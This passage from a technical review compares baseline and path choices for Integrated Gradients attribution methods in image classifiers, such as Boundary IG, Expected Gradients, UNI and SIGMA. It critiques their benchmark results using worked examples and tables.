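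But 3:1 is the ratio of the slopes at the input, and IG was meant to look beyond those slopes. In the saturation example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, a baseline of 1.5 for the input 2 gives $x$ no credit. The actual method's baselines are not so close to the input. Images with similar logits can have completely different pixels, and the researchers used only nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a cluster holds more than 100 of them on average. The baselines are local only in that the network treats them much as it treats the input.

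They tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradients per map for each path method:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
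| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The local method improves on Expected Gradients by 0.044 and 0.021 on insertion, but by only 0.005 and 0.002 on deletion. The paper says the local method consistently outperforms all related methods, but the plain gradient has a much better deletion score on ResNet-34.

The evidence about the background consists of example maps, and the paper does not measure how much credit falls there. Some of that credit may be sampling noise, since 20 draws leave a lot of it in an Expected Gradients map. Consistent with this, Expected Gradients improved with more draws. The local method with five draws still beat Expected Gradients with 20, so local references may make better use of a few draws even if they do not correct a bias.

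### Unequal weights

Instead of excluding unhelpful baselines, a method can give them less weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, compute a full IG map for each baseline and combine the maps:

$$\mathrm{WG}_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(k)}\big), \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{D_k}.$$

Here $D_k$ is the number of top-ranked pixels in the map from baseline $k$ that have to be masked to halve the model's score. A baseline gets a large weight if masking a few of its top pixels is enough. Searching for $D_k$ requires about 16 extra model evaluations per baseline for a 224 × 224 image. The method also needs a complete map for every baseline, so it loses the main efficiency advantage of Expected Gradients, which uses one gradient per baseline.

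The paper claims improvements of 10% to 35% over Expected Gradients, with 5 to 10 baselines per image. On ResNet50, the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.045 to 0.029, and across six networks it fell by 24% to 35%. However, the weights come from almost the same test, because they depend on $D_k$, which measures how soon the deletion curve falls to half its starting value. A method that gives more weight to maps with good deletion behaviour should do well on deletion, whether or not it explains the model better.

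The second measure is more independent because it compares the top-ranked pixels with an outline of the object. Improvements on this measure were smaller. On ResNet50 the score rose from 0.390 to 0.447, or about 15%. For VGG19 the paper reports a gain of 15.34%, but the scores it lists rose from 0.427 to 0.457, which is 7%.

Tran and colleagues also claim that their method is more stable. Their proof assumes that each baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its attributions, but the method's weights depend on masking, and they do not show that these match the weights the proof assumes. They also cite the smaller standard deviations in their results, but these measure how much the test scores vary from image to image, which is little evidence of whether the map for one image would change.

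In the running example, the weights make no difference. Setting either feature to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so masking one feature is enough for each of the four corners, and $D_k = 1$ for all of them. Even the baseline $(1,1)$, which gives both features an attribution of zero, keeps its full weight. The result is $(0.375, 0.375)$, the same as for Expected Gradients.

### When the telling feature is an absence

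In medical images, low pixel values may be what identifies a disease. According to *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), a black baseline gives zero importance to lesions in diabetic retinopathy because their pixel values are close to the baseline. In practice the loss of attribution is only partial, since IG still scored well on retina images in Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests.

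Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on three datasets in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. The first contained pressure recordings of the oesophagus during swallowing (manometry), where several disorders show up as weak or absent pressure. The second contained chest X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung, which can appear as a dark region. The third contained brain MRI scans in which tumours are mostly bright. The classifier was a Swin Transformer, a type of image network.

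They propose that the baseline should be a healthy version of the same patient's image. To make one, they encode the image with a variational autoencoder and adjust the latent values until the classifier is confident that the decoded image is normal. This image is called a counterfactual. A user can run IG from it, or generate 50 slightly different ones and average over them as in Expected Gradients. The table gives ROC-AUC against the regions that specialists had marked as abnormal, for 80 pressure recordings, 263 X-rays and 277 brain scans:

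| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 counterfactuals | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Geiger and colleagues argue that even training data can be a poor baseline when a disease appears as the absence of something, but in their results this weakness seems mild. On manometry, where the problem should be worst, training images were the best of the conventional baselines and came within 0.04 of the counterfactual. Training images did relatively worse on the X-rays, where an all-white baseline came first, but a single counterfactual did no better. They also report that the autoencoder sometimes failed to produce realistic healthy X-rays.

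Counterfactuals had a clearer advantage in reducing attribution outside the marked region. On manometry, the share outside fell from 0.82 with training images to 0.73 with one counterfactual, and on brain scans it fell from 0.75 to 0.62, so more than half of the attribution was still outside the region in both cases.

The design of the baseline explains part of this improvement. A good counterfactual changes little outside the diseased area, and unchanged pixels receive zero attribution. A map could therefore score well because the autoencoder changed the right region, even if the classifier also relied on something elsewhere in the image, such as a hospital's label. A useful control would be to score the difference between the patient's image and the counterfactual, without the classifier's gradients. The counterfactual is still a sensible baseline for someone who wants to know why the model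 classified this patient as ill rather than healthy. Using real images from healthy patients as baselines would address nearly the same question without a generative model, but the healthy patients' anatomy would differ from this patient's.

### Baselines drawn from the line itself

Kamalov and colleagues propose Path-Sampled IG, which needs neither a dataset nor a generative model. It starts with an ordinary baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and draws further baselines at random from the straight line between $x'$ and the input. A baseline at position $s$ is $x' + s(x - x')$, and IG from there covers only the rest of the line:

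$$\mathrm{IG}_i\big(x,\; x' + s(x - x')\big) = \int_s^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)\; d\alpha.$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only when the baseline lies before it, that is, when $s \le \alpha$. If $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability $\alpha$. Averaging over all baselines therefore gives

$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)\; d\alpha.$$

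This is IG with each gradient weighted by $\alpha$, so gradients near the input get the most weight. For another sampling distribution, the weight is the probability that $s$ is at most $\alpha$. In the running example, both slopes equal $\alpha$, so each feature's attribution is $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$. The attributions sum to $2/3$, which is the output at the input ($1$) minus the average output along the line ($1/3$).

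The method still assigns zero attribution to a pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline $x'$, because that pixel stays black along the whole line between them.

The main claimed benefit of Path-Sampled IG is lower variance. Kamalov and colleagues treat each gradient on the line as a signal plus random noise that is uncorrelated between positions. With weight $w(\alpha)$, the variance of an attribution is then proportional to $\int_0^1 w(\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$. This integral is 1 for IG and $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$ for Path-Sampled IG. In simulations with 1,000 trials each, the variance fell to about a third for a linear, a quadratic and an S-shaped function. For the linear function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, it fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333.

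The weights also shrink the signal, however, and the paper does not compare the two effects. The comparison that follows is a check on its formulas and does not come from the paper. If the gradient is constant, the attribution falls to $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$ of its IG value, so the squared signal falls to $1/4$. The variance relative to the squared signal changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1/3}{1/4} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

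The noise is therefore larger relative to the attributions than before. Multiplying every IG attribution by one half would reduce the variance further, to a quarter, without changing how the heat map looks.

In general, let $\bar\alpha$ be the share of the signal that survives the weighting. The relative variance changes by $1/(3\bar\alpha^2)$, which is an improvement only if $\bar\alpha$ is above $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. This requires most of the signal to lie in the half of the line nearer the input:

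| Where the output rises | Share of signal kept | Relative variance (IG = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly along the line | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Running example, $x_1x_2$ | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Evenly over the last tenth | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 90% of the rise in the first 28% | at most 0.35 | at least 2.7 |

The last row applies to the sum of the attributions and uses the average curve that Miglani and colleagues found for Inception-v3. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a similar curve for Inception V4, with large gradients close to the black baseline and a nearly flat output after that. For such networks, Path-Sampled IG suppresses the part of the line where the output changes and emphasises the saturated part. Signal accumulates early on the path, along with the noise that Kamalov and colleagues say the weighting filters out.

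The assumption of uncorrelated noise is also doubtful, since Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different positions on the line tended to correlate. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the fall in variance to one third does not show that the maps are more reliable. That would require reporting the noise relative to the size of the attributions on real networks.

### Baselines with a neutral prediction

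Another approach is to choose a baseline that is uninformative to the model, regardless of how it looks to a person. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) uses the input for which the model's prediction is least certain, which for a classifier means that the class probabilities are as equal as possible. The paper tests this on synthetic tabular data where the features that determine the label are known. It runs IG with 100 steps from baselines across the whole valid range and compares the error of the explanations with the model's uncertainty. The two followed similar trends and reached their extremes at roughly the same baselines. This supports the approach for small problems with known answers, but is only limited evidence for image networks.

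A model can also be uncertain in more than one way. With 1,000 classes, the least certain prediction gives each class a probability of 0.001. But a model can also be undecided between just two classes, as it is on the decision boundary. Haug and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Izzo and colleagues that a baseline should lie on this boundary, but they left this baseline out of their tests because it had no public implementation and worked only for certain networks.

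Many baselines can give the same neutral prediction. Suppose that the running function is a score and that 0.5 is neutral. Any point with $x_1x_2 = 0.5$ is then a neutral baseline. From $(0.5, 1)$, IG gives the input $(1,1)$ attributions of $(0.5, 0)$. From $(1, 0.5)$ it gives $(0, 0.5)$, and from $(0.71, 0.71)$ it gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Each pair sums to 0.5, but the split between the features depends on the baseline. A method that uses neutral baselines therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, and Boundary IG uses the one nearest to the input.

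## Boundary IG: starting from the nearest decision boundary

Wang and colleagues ask which features keep an input on its side of the decision boundary. The answer should depend on the boundary near that input, and a black image may be far from that part of the boundary, so they start the path at the nearest boundary point instead.

### Boundaries that are not there

A linear classifier predicts one class when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so its boundary is flat and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Wang and colleagues regard this normal vector as the only faithful explanation of such a classifier. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the integral inside IG all recover it up to scale for every input.

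A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs covers one region of input space, where the network is a linear function with its own weights. The gradient at an input is given by the weights of its region. If the nearest part of the decision boundary lies in another region, these weights may describe a boundary that doesn't exist.

A small network shows the problem. Suppose that it predicts a class whenever this score is positive:

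$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(6 - 3x_1 - 4x_2).$$

At $(1,1)$ the ReLU is inactive, the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ seems irrelevant. This gradient is normal to the line $x_1 = 0$. The point on that line nearest the input is $(0, 1)$, where the score is −2, so the class has already changed on the way there. The nearest real boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$, in which both features have equal weight, and its nearest point is $(0.75, 0.75)$.

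Real networks often behave like this too. As evidence, Wang and colleagues note that attacks that recompute the gradient many times usually outperform attacks that take a single step along it.

One remedy is to use the gradient at the nearest boundary point, which is $(4, 4)$ in this example. But this reflects only one flat piece of the boundary, and a real network has many pieces near each input. Boundary IG averages the gradient over the whole line from the boundary point $x'$ to the input. In a ReLU network this gives

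$$\mathrm{BoundaryIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \sum_k \ell_k\, w_{k,i},$$

where $\ell_k$ is the share of the line inside region $k$ and $w_k$ contains the weights there. In the example, $3/7$ of the line has weights $(4, 4)$ and $4/7$ has weights $(1, 0)$. Each feature moves by 0.25, so the attributions are $(0.57, 0.43)$ and sum to the score of 1. IG from a black image does the same over a much longer line, and Wang and colleagues argue that it can pick up boundaries with little bearing on this prediction.

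### When the plain gradient is good enough

Proposition 1 in the paper gives a condition under which the plain gradient approximates the boundary's normal vector. Suppose that the gradient map is $(\lambda, \delta)$-locally robust at $x$, as defined earlier for the local Lipschitz measure, and that the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within distance $\delta$. If $n$ is the normal vector at $x'$, then

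$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|.$$

The proof takes one step because Wang and colleagues define $n$ as the gradient at $x'$, and the assumption already limits how much the gradient can change within distance $\delta$. The strength of the bound therefore depends on $\lambda$. For an input near the edge of its ReLU region, $\lambda$ can be very large, and the bound then allows almost any difference. The proposition shows when a boundary search is unnecessary, but not that boundary maps are more accurate.

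In a classifier with a separate logit for each class, the boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal. Its normal is the gradient of the difference between the logits, but the proof uses the gradient of one logit. If the two logits are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2 + 0.5$, for example, the boundary is $x_1 = 0.5$ and its normal is $(1, 0)$, while the gradient of the first logit is $(1, 1)$. Boundary IG still handles this case correctly. Only $x_1$ changes between the nearest boundary point, $(0.5, 1)$, and the input, $(1, 1)$, so the attributions are $(0.5, 0)$.

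Wang and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer networks, averaging the network over noisy copies of the input reduces how much the gradient at the input can differ from the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and that more noise reduces it further. They found the same trend on a ResNet50 with 500 images and 50 noisy copies of each. SmoothGrad computes this averaged gradient, so they recommend it when a boundary search would take too much computation.

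### Searching for the boundary

Finding the exact nearest boundary point of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues approximate it with adversarial attacks:

1. Run projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image away from its predicted class and pulls it back if it exceeds a set distance from the original. For the standard ImageNet network, they try seven limits from 0.14 to 1.1.
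2. Run two further attacks. Carlini-Wagner (CW) looks for a small change that alters the class, and AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
3. Keep the closest image that the network assigns to a different class.
4. If no attack changes the class, keep the last image from PGD.
5. Run IG from that image to the input, with 20 points on the line.

On a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, this search succeeded for 72.1% of images. The mean distance was 0.549 with PGD alone, and adding the other two attacks reduced it only to 0.548.

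For the remaining 27.9%, the network still assigns the baseline to the original class. IG from such a baseline satisfies completeness, but the path never reaches a boundary, so "boundary attribution" is the wrong name for it. At the same rate, about 420 of the 1,500 images in the main accuracy test would have such baselines. The paper's scores combine both groups. Separate scores would have shown whether reaching the boundary matters or whether any nearby point with a lower logit works equally well.

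A successful search may not find the nearest boundary point either. On CIFAR-10, PGD alone gave a mean distance of 0.412, and adding CW cut it to 0.120. The agreement between the three attacks on ImageNet is some reassurance, although all of them could miss the same nearer points. An adversarial example also usually lies slightly beyond the boundary. Repeatedly halving the interval between the example and the input would find the crossing point with little computation.

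### Two nearest points in the running example

In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, let the predicted class change where $x_1x_2 = 0.09$. For a boundary point $(a, b)$ with $s = a + b$, the squared distance to the input is

$$(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 = (s-1)^2 + 1 - 2ab = (s-1)^2 + 0.82.$$

This is smallest when $s = 1$. The two coordinates then have sum 1 and product 0.09, so they are the roots of $t^2 - t + 0.09 = 0$, which are 0.9 and 0.1. The two nearest points are therefore $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, both at distance $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.906$. The symmetric point $(0.3, 0.3)$ is slightly further away, at 0.990.

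From $(0.9, 0.1)$, feature 1 travels 0.1 and feature 2 travels 0.9. Each feature's average slope is halfway between the other feature's values at the two ends:

$$\phi_1 = 0.1 \times \frac{0.1 + 1}{2} = 0.055, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.9 \times \frac{0.9 + 1}{2} = 0.855.$$

The attributions sum to 0.91, the difference between the boundary value of 0.09 and 1. The other nearest boundary point gives $(0.855, 0.055)$. The method does not specify which of the two points to use, and a later section explains how this affects symmetry and continuity.

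The example also shows that an approximate search for a nearest boundary point may give attributions far from those the definition calls for. The boundary point $(0.545, 0.165)$ is only 5% further from the input than the nearest points, but IG from there gives $(0.265, 0.645)$, which raises the share of feature 1 from 6% to 29%.

The plain gradient at the input is $(1, 1)$, while the normal at $(0.9, 0.1)$ is $(0.1, 0.9)$. Proposition 1 holds here with $\lambda = 1$, since the difference between the two vectors has length 0.906, which equals the distance to the boundary. But the vectors point almost 40 degrees apart, so the gradient is a poor substitute for the normal even with a modest $\lambda$.

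### Does the map show the model or the attack?

Boundary IG multiplies each pixel's average slope by the tiny difference between the input and an adversarial example. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a distance of 0.549 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0014 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered image in such a file would round most of the changes away. The original IG paper's warning about adversarial baselines applies here, since the map may partly reflect the attack instead of the model.

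The linear classifier allows an exact check, which follows from the definition of Boundary IG and is not in the paper. For a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the nearest boundary point is $x' = x - f(x)\,w / \|w\|^2$, so

$$\mathrm{BoundaryIG}_i(x) = f(x)\, \frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{f(x)}\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The map is the squared adversarial change multiplied by a constant, so in this case it shows the attack itself. But the change points along the normal vector, which Wang and colleagues regard as the explanation, so the attack also represents the classifier accurately.

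Squaring loses the sign, however. For $f = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ and the input $(3, 1)$, where the score is 5, the nearest boundary point is $(2.4, 1.8)$:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG from (0, 0) | 9 | −4 |
| Boundary IG | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Feature 2 lowers the score compared with a zero baseline, but it gets the larger positive share compared with the boundary because it is low enough to keep the input in its class. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but a reader who sees a positive attribution for feature 2 could easily conclude that increasing the feature would raise the score. Every input in this class also gets the same shares, 36% and 64%, because the shares here depend only on the classifier's sensitivity to each feature. The input affects only the total.

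In a deep network, the attack may not find the direction of the nearest boundary, and two attacks can end at different points. The published experiments compare the attacks by distance and success rate but not by the resulting attribution maps. A useful control would be to use the size of the adversarial change at each pixel as an attribution map. If this map did as well as Boundary IG in the accuracy tests, the integration would be adding little.

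Kapishnikov and colleagues blame part of the noise in IG maps on adversarial examples along the path, and Boundary IG deliberately starts from one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttEXplore* that training images generally lie far from the decision boundary. If so, inputs near the boundary are probably unlike the training data, and the boundary itself may be inaccurate. An inaccurate boundary still determines the network's predictions, so its inaccuracy matters only to someone who wants to learn about the objects in the photographs. The inputs being unlike the training data is a more serious problem, because the slopes near them may be erratic.

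### Scores inside the bounding box

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 correctly classified photographs from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, in which the object's box covered less than 80% of the image. The table gives results for the standard ResNet50, and higher scores are better on every measure:

| Measure | Plain gradient | Gradient at the boundary | IG | SmoothGrad | Boundary IG |
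|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Energy game | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Positive percentage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Concentration | 3.92 | 3.88 | 3.97 | 4.06 | 4.35 |

The largest gain is in positive percentage, but most of that gain probably comes from how the baseline is constructed. In the linear case, Boundary IG gives no negative attributions, so its positive percentage is 1 for any box. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the choice of baseline may partly explain the high scores for positive percentage and concentration.

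The other gains are smaller. Boundary IG beats IG by 0.04 on localization and on the energy game, where SmoothGrad does slightly better than both. IG may also have been at a disadvantage because both methods used 20 points. IG's line from a black image is hundreds of times longer than Boundary IG's line from a nearby adversarial example, so its integration error can be larger.

The gradient at the boundary scored no better than the plain gradient, which counts against the theory that the boundary's normal vector is the explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attribution map has to combine several pieces of the boundary. Boundary IG may also do better because it multiplies by the adversarial change, which the boundary gradient does not. Multiplying the plain gradient by the same change would help to separate these explanations.

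The version of the paper published in 2022 also measures how often the strongest attributions overlap the box by more than half. Boundary IG again failed to beat SmoothGrad on the standard network. Wang and colleagues call the comparison unfair because SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the network, not the original. They may be right, but a hand-drawn box can't show which map is more faithful to the original network.

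In another test, the network classified a photograph of a black dog and a white dog as a Labrador retriever. IG with a black baseline gave the white dog's body positive attributions and the black dog a mixture of positive and negative ones. In the Boundary IG map, the black dog was the most important. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to English foxhound, while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This result supports Boundary IG more directly than the box scores do because it tests the model's behaviour, but it comes from a single photograph.

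### IG on robustly trained networks

Wang and colleagues also wanted to explain why attribution maps look cleaner on adversarially trained networks. If adversarial training smooths the decision boundary, gradients near the input should already align with the boundary's normal, so Boundary IG should add little.

Wang and colleagues measured the average distance between the IG and Boundary IG maps. On ImageNet, it was 17.07 for the standard network and 0.69 for one trained to resist changes of up to 3.0 in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 31.22 for the standard network to 2.73 for the robust one. They conclude that ordinary IG on a robust network gives "effectively identical explanations" with much less computation.

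The figures do not support quite so strong a conclusion. A plain distance also shrinks when the maps themselves shrink, and adversarial training tends to reduce a network's gradients. The box scores on the same robust network also still differ:

| Measure, robust ResNet50 | IG | Boundary IG |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Energy game | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Positive percentage | 0.65 | 0.92 |
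| Concentration | 4.37 | 5.03 |

If the two maps were nearly the same, these scores should be too, but the gap on the energy game is 0.09, even larger than the 0.04 on the standard network.

The standard network provides somewhat better evidence. Photographs whose IG map lay closer to the Boundary IG map tended to have higher IG scores for localization (correlation 0.35) and the energy game (0.30), but concentration showed no relationship (−0.03). Agreement with nearby boundaries may therefore partly explain why some maps look better than others, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

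### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, also start from adversarial examples but use a curved path and several wrong classes. Since class probabilities sum to 1, the gradient of the true class's probability is minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. They therefore explain why the network chose the true class by summing explanations of why it did not choose each of the others.

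For each of 20 randomly chosen wrong classes, the algorithm moves the image in small steps that make the wrong class more likely. At each step it adds to every pixel's attribution

$$-\frac{\partial f_{\text{true}}}{\partial x_i} \times \Delta x_i,$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is the pixel's movement. It stops when the network predicts the wrong class or after a maximum number of steps, 20 in their timing example. The final map is the sum over the 20 classes.

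The separate maps can be informative on their own. For a photograph of a koala, the map against the class "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal. The map against "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats do not.

Steepest ascent does not, in general, follow a straight line in the network's last layer of features. Pan and colleagues justify the curved path by arguing that steepest ascent does, and that the shortest path ought to lie in that layer. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of these features and $w$ contains the class weights, a step along the input gradient $J^\top w$ moves the features in the direction $JJ^\top w$, which usually differs from $w$. The algorithm also uses only the signs of the gradient, which takes it further from steepest ascent.

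In the running example, the two slopes at $(1,1)$ are equal, so the path runs down the diagonal to the boundary at $(0.3, 0.3)$. This endpoint is 9% further from the input than the nearest boundary points, but both features receive the same attribution, $0.455$, whereas Boundary IG gives them different attributions.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
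|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

The method has the best insertion scores and the worst deletion scores on both networks. Pan and colleagues argue that such low deletion scores carry little information. On InceptionV3, the plain gradient, which requires only one gradient computation, comes within 0.024 of the method's insertion score.

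The evidence on whether the curve helps is mixed. When Pan and colleagues replaced it with a straight line, their example maps became sparser, with high scores scattered instead of concentrated on the object. In Wang and colleagues' box test on the standard ResNet50, Boundary IG with its straight path scored higher on all four measures, for example 0.38 against 0.33 on localization. But the two methods also end at different adversarial examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path.

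### Unlearned baselines

UNI, which stands for unlearning-based neural interpretations, searches for a baseline that resembles the input as a slightly damaged network would see it. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, first change the network's weights $\theta$ by one step that increases its loss on the image:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|}.$$

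The altered network has partly unlearned this image and is less confident about it. The algorithm then takes ten steps to find a nearby image for which the original network's class probabilities match those of the altered network. That image is the baseline, and ordinary IG runs from there along a straight line.

UNI's baseline doesn't have to lie on a decision boundary. The algorithm fixes the baseline's distance from the input at 0.25, which is less than half of Boundary IG's mean distance if both papers measure pixel values on the same scale. In the running example, the lowest output at this distance is 0.68, at $(0.82, 0.82)$. If UNI used that point as its baseline, each feature would get 0.16. Because the baseline is so close to the input, the attributions would explain only the last third of the output.

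UNI had the highest insertion score on all six networks tested. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Adversarial Gradient Integration, 0.36 for Guided IG and 0.26 for IG. The default was 15 steps, fewer than the original IG paper recommends. A short path needs fewer steps, so this setting probably favours UNI.

Choi and colleagues also check whether the network's confidence rises steadily along the path, as it should if the baseline lacks the features that matter. On ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position and confidence was 0.97 for UNI, 0.69 for IG and 0.45 for Guided IG. However, confidence will rise steadily along almost any sufficiently short path from a less confident point, because a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. UNI's high correlation is therefore weak evidence that its baseline lacks the important features.

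Another test correlates the attributions of random groups of pixels with the fall in confidence when those pixels are removed. UNI had the highest score on most networks, but scores were low for every method, between 0.05 and 0.18. They are also absolute values, so reversing every sign in a map would not change its score.

UNI's maps changed less under attack than IG's. For VGG-16, 35.7% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with UNI, compared with 25.5% with IG. For a vision transformer, the figures were 40.7% and 17.1%. ResNet-18 and the Swin Transformer have the same results as each other for every method on both robustness measures. This looks like a copying error, so it is safer to rely on the results for the other four networks.

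### SIGMA

*IG2* builds both its path and its baseline with gradients from a counterfactual, an image that the network assigns to another class. The user has to choose a reference image and the network layer in which to compare it with the input. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIGMA to remove both choices.

At each step, SIGMA makes two copies of the image, one with a random pattern of small positive and negative changes added and one with the same pattern subtracted. It compares the network's confidence in the original class on the two copies, then changes the image in the direction that lowers that confidence. It repeats this until the confidence falls below 1%. Because the path is random, the method averages over seven paths.

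SIGMA weights the gradients differently from the other path methods. If $g_k$ is the gradient map at step $k$ and $f_k$ is the confidence there, the attributions are

$$\phi_i = \sum_k g_{k,i}\; \frac{f_{k-1} - f_k}{\sum_j g_{k,j}}.$$

The attributions at each step sum to the fall in confidence, so completeness holds. But the formula leaves out how far each pixel moved, which causes problems when gradients have mixed signs. For the linear score $3x_1 - 4x_2$, the gradients sum to −1. A path that takes the score from 5 to 0 gives attributions of $(-15, 20)$. These sum to 5, but their signs are opposite to the weights' signs and their sizes are far larger than the change in score. Image gradients usually have mixed signs, so their sum can be near zero at some step, which gives that step an enormous weight.

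The running example avoids this problem because both gradients are positive. From $(1,1)$, each random pattern either lowers the two features together or leaves both unchanged. The image follows the diagonal until the output is about 0.01, and each feature gets an attribution of about 0.495, almost the same as with IG.

Results on real images were mixed. The first four rows give the area under the Softmax Information Curve for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the rest compare the maps with expert annotations of 1,000 images from each dataset. The pointing game is the share of maps whose highest score falls inside the annotated region.

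| Test | IG | Guided IG | IG2 | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information curve, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Information curve, InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Information curve, MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Information curve, vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |
| Pointing game, lung scans | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game, baggage X-rays | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

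SIGMA led on the three convolutional networks, though by only 0.01 on two of them. On lung scans, IG's highest score fell inside the marked nodule in 94% of cases, compared with 58% for SIGMA. On the baggage X-rays, SIGMA did much better than IG but only slightly better than Guided IG.

Random paths also add sampling variation. Henry and colleagues use the differences between paths to estimate a standard error for each pixel. For a photograph of a goldfish, the map became visibly cleaner as they raised the number of paths from 20 to 200 and then 2,000. The accuracy tests used seven paths, so their maps probably still contained a lot of sampling noise.

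## Which axioms each variant keeps, and where its attributions jump

The original argument for IG was that no other single-path method has all of its desirable properties. If that is right, a method that changes the path must lose at least one of them. The proof had gaps, which later work closed by adding axioms. These axioms help identify what Guided IG and Boundary IG lose, and why Expected Gradients loses less.

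### Repairing the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. For the first claim, they relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing a shared cost.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that this theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall when a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows methods that the theorem had excluded.

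The counterexample uses the product $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$ and finally to $(1,0)$. Feature 1 gains 1 on the middle leg and feature 2 loses 1 on the last, so the attributions are $(1, -1)$. Path methods with detours like this satisfy all four axioms. But a monotone path, on which no feature ever moves away from its input value, can't give a negative attribution here because neither slope is ever negative along it, so no average of monotone paths can produce the $-1$.

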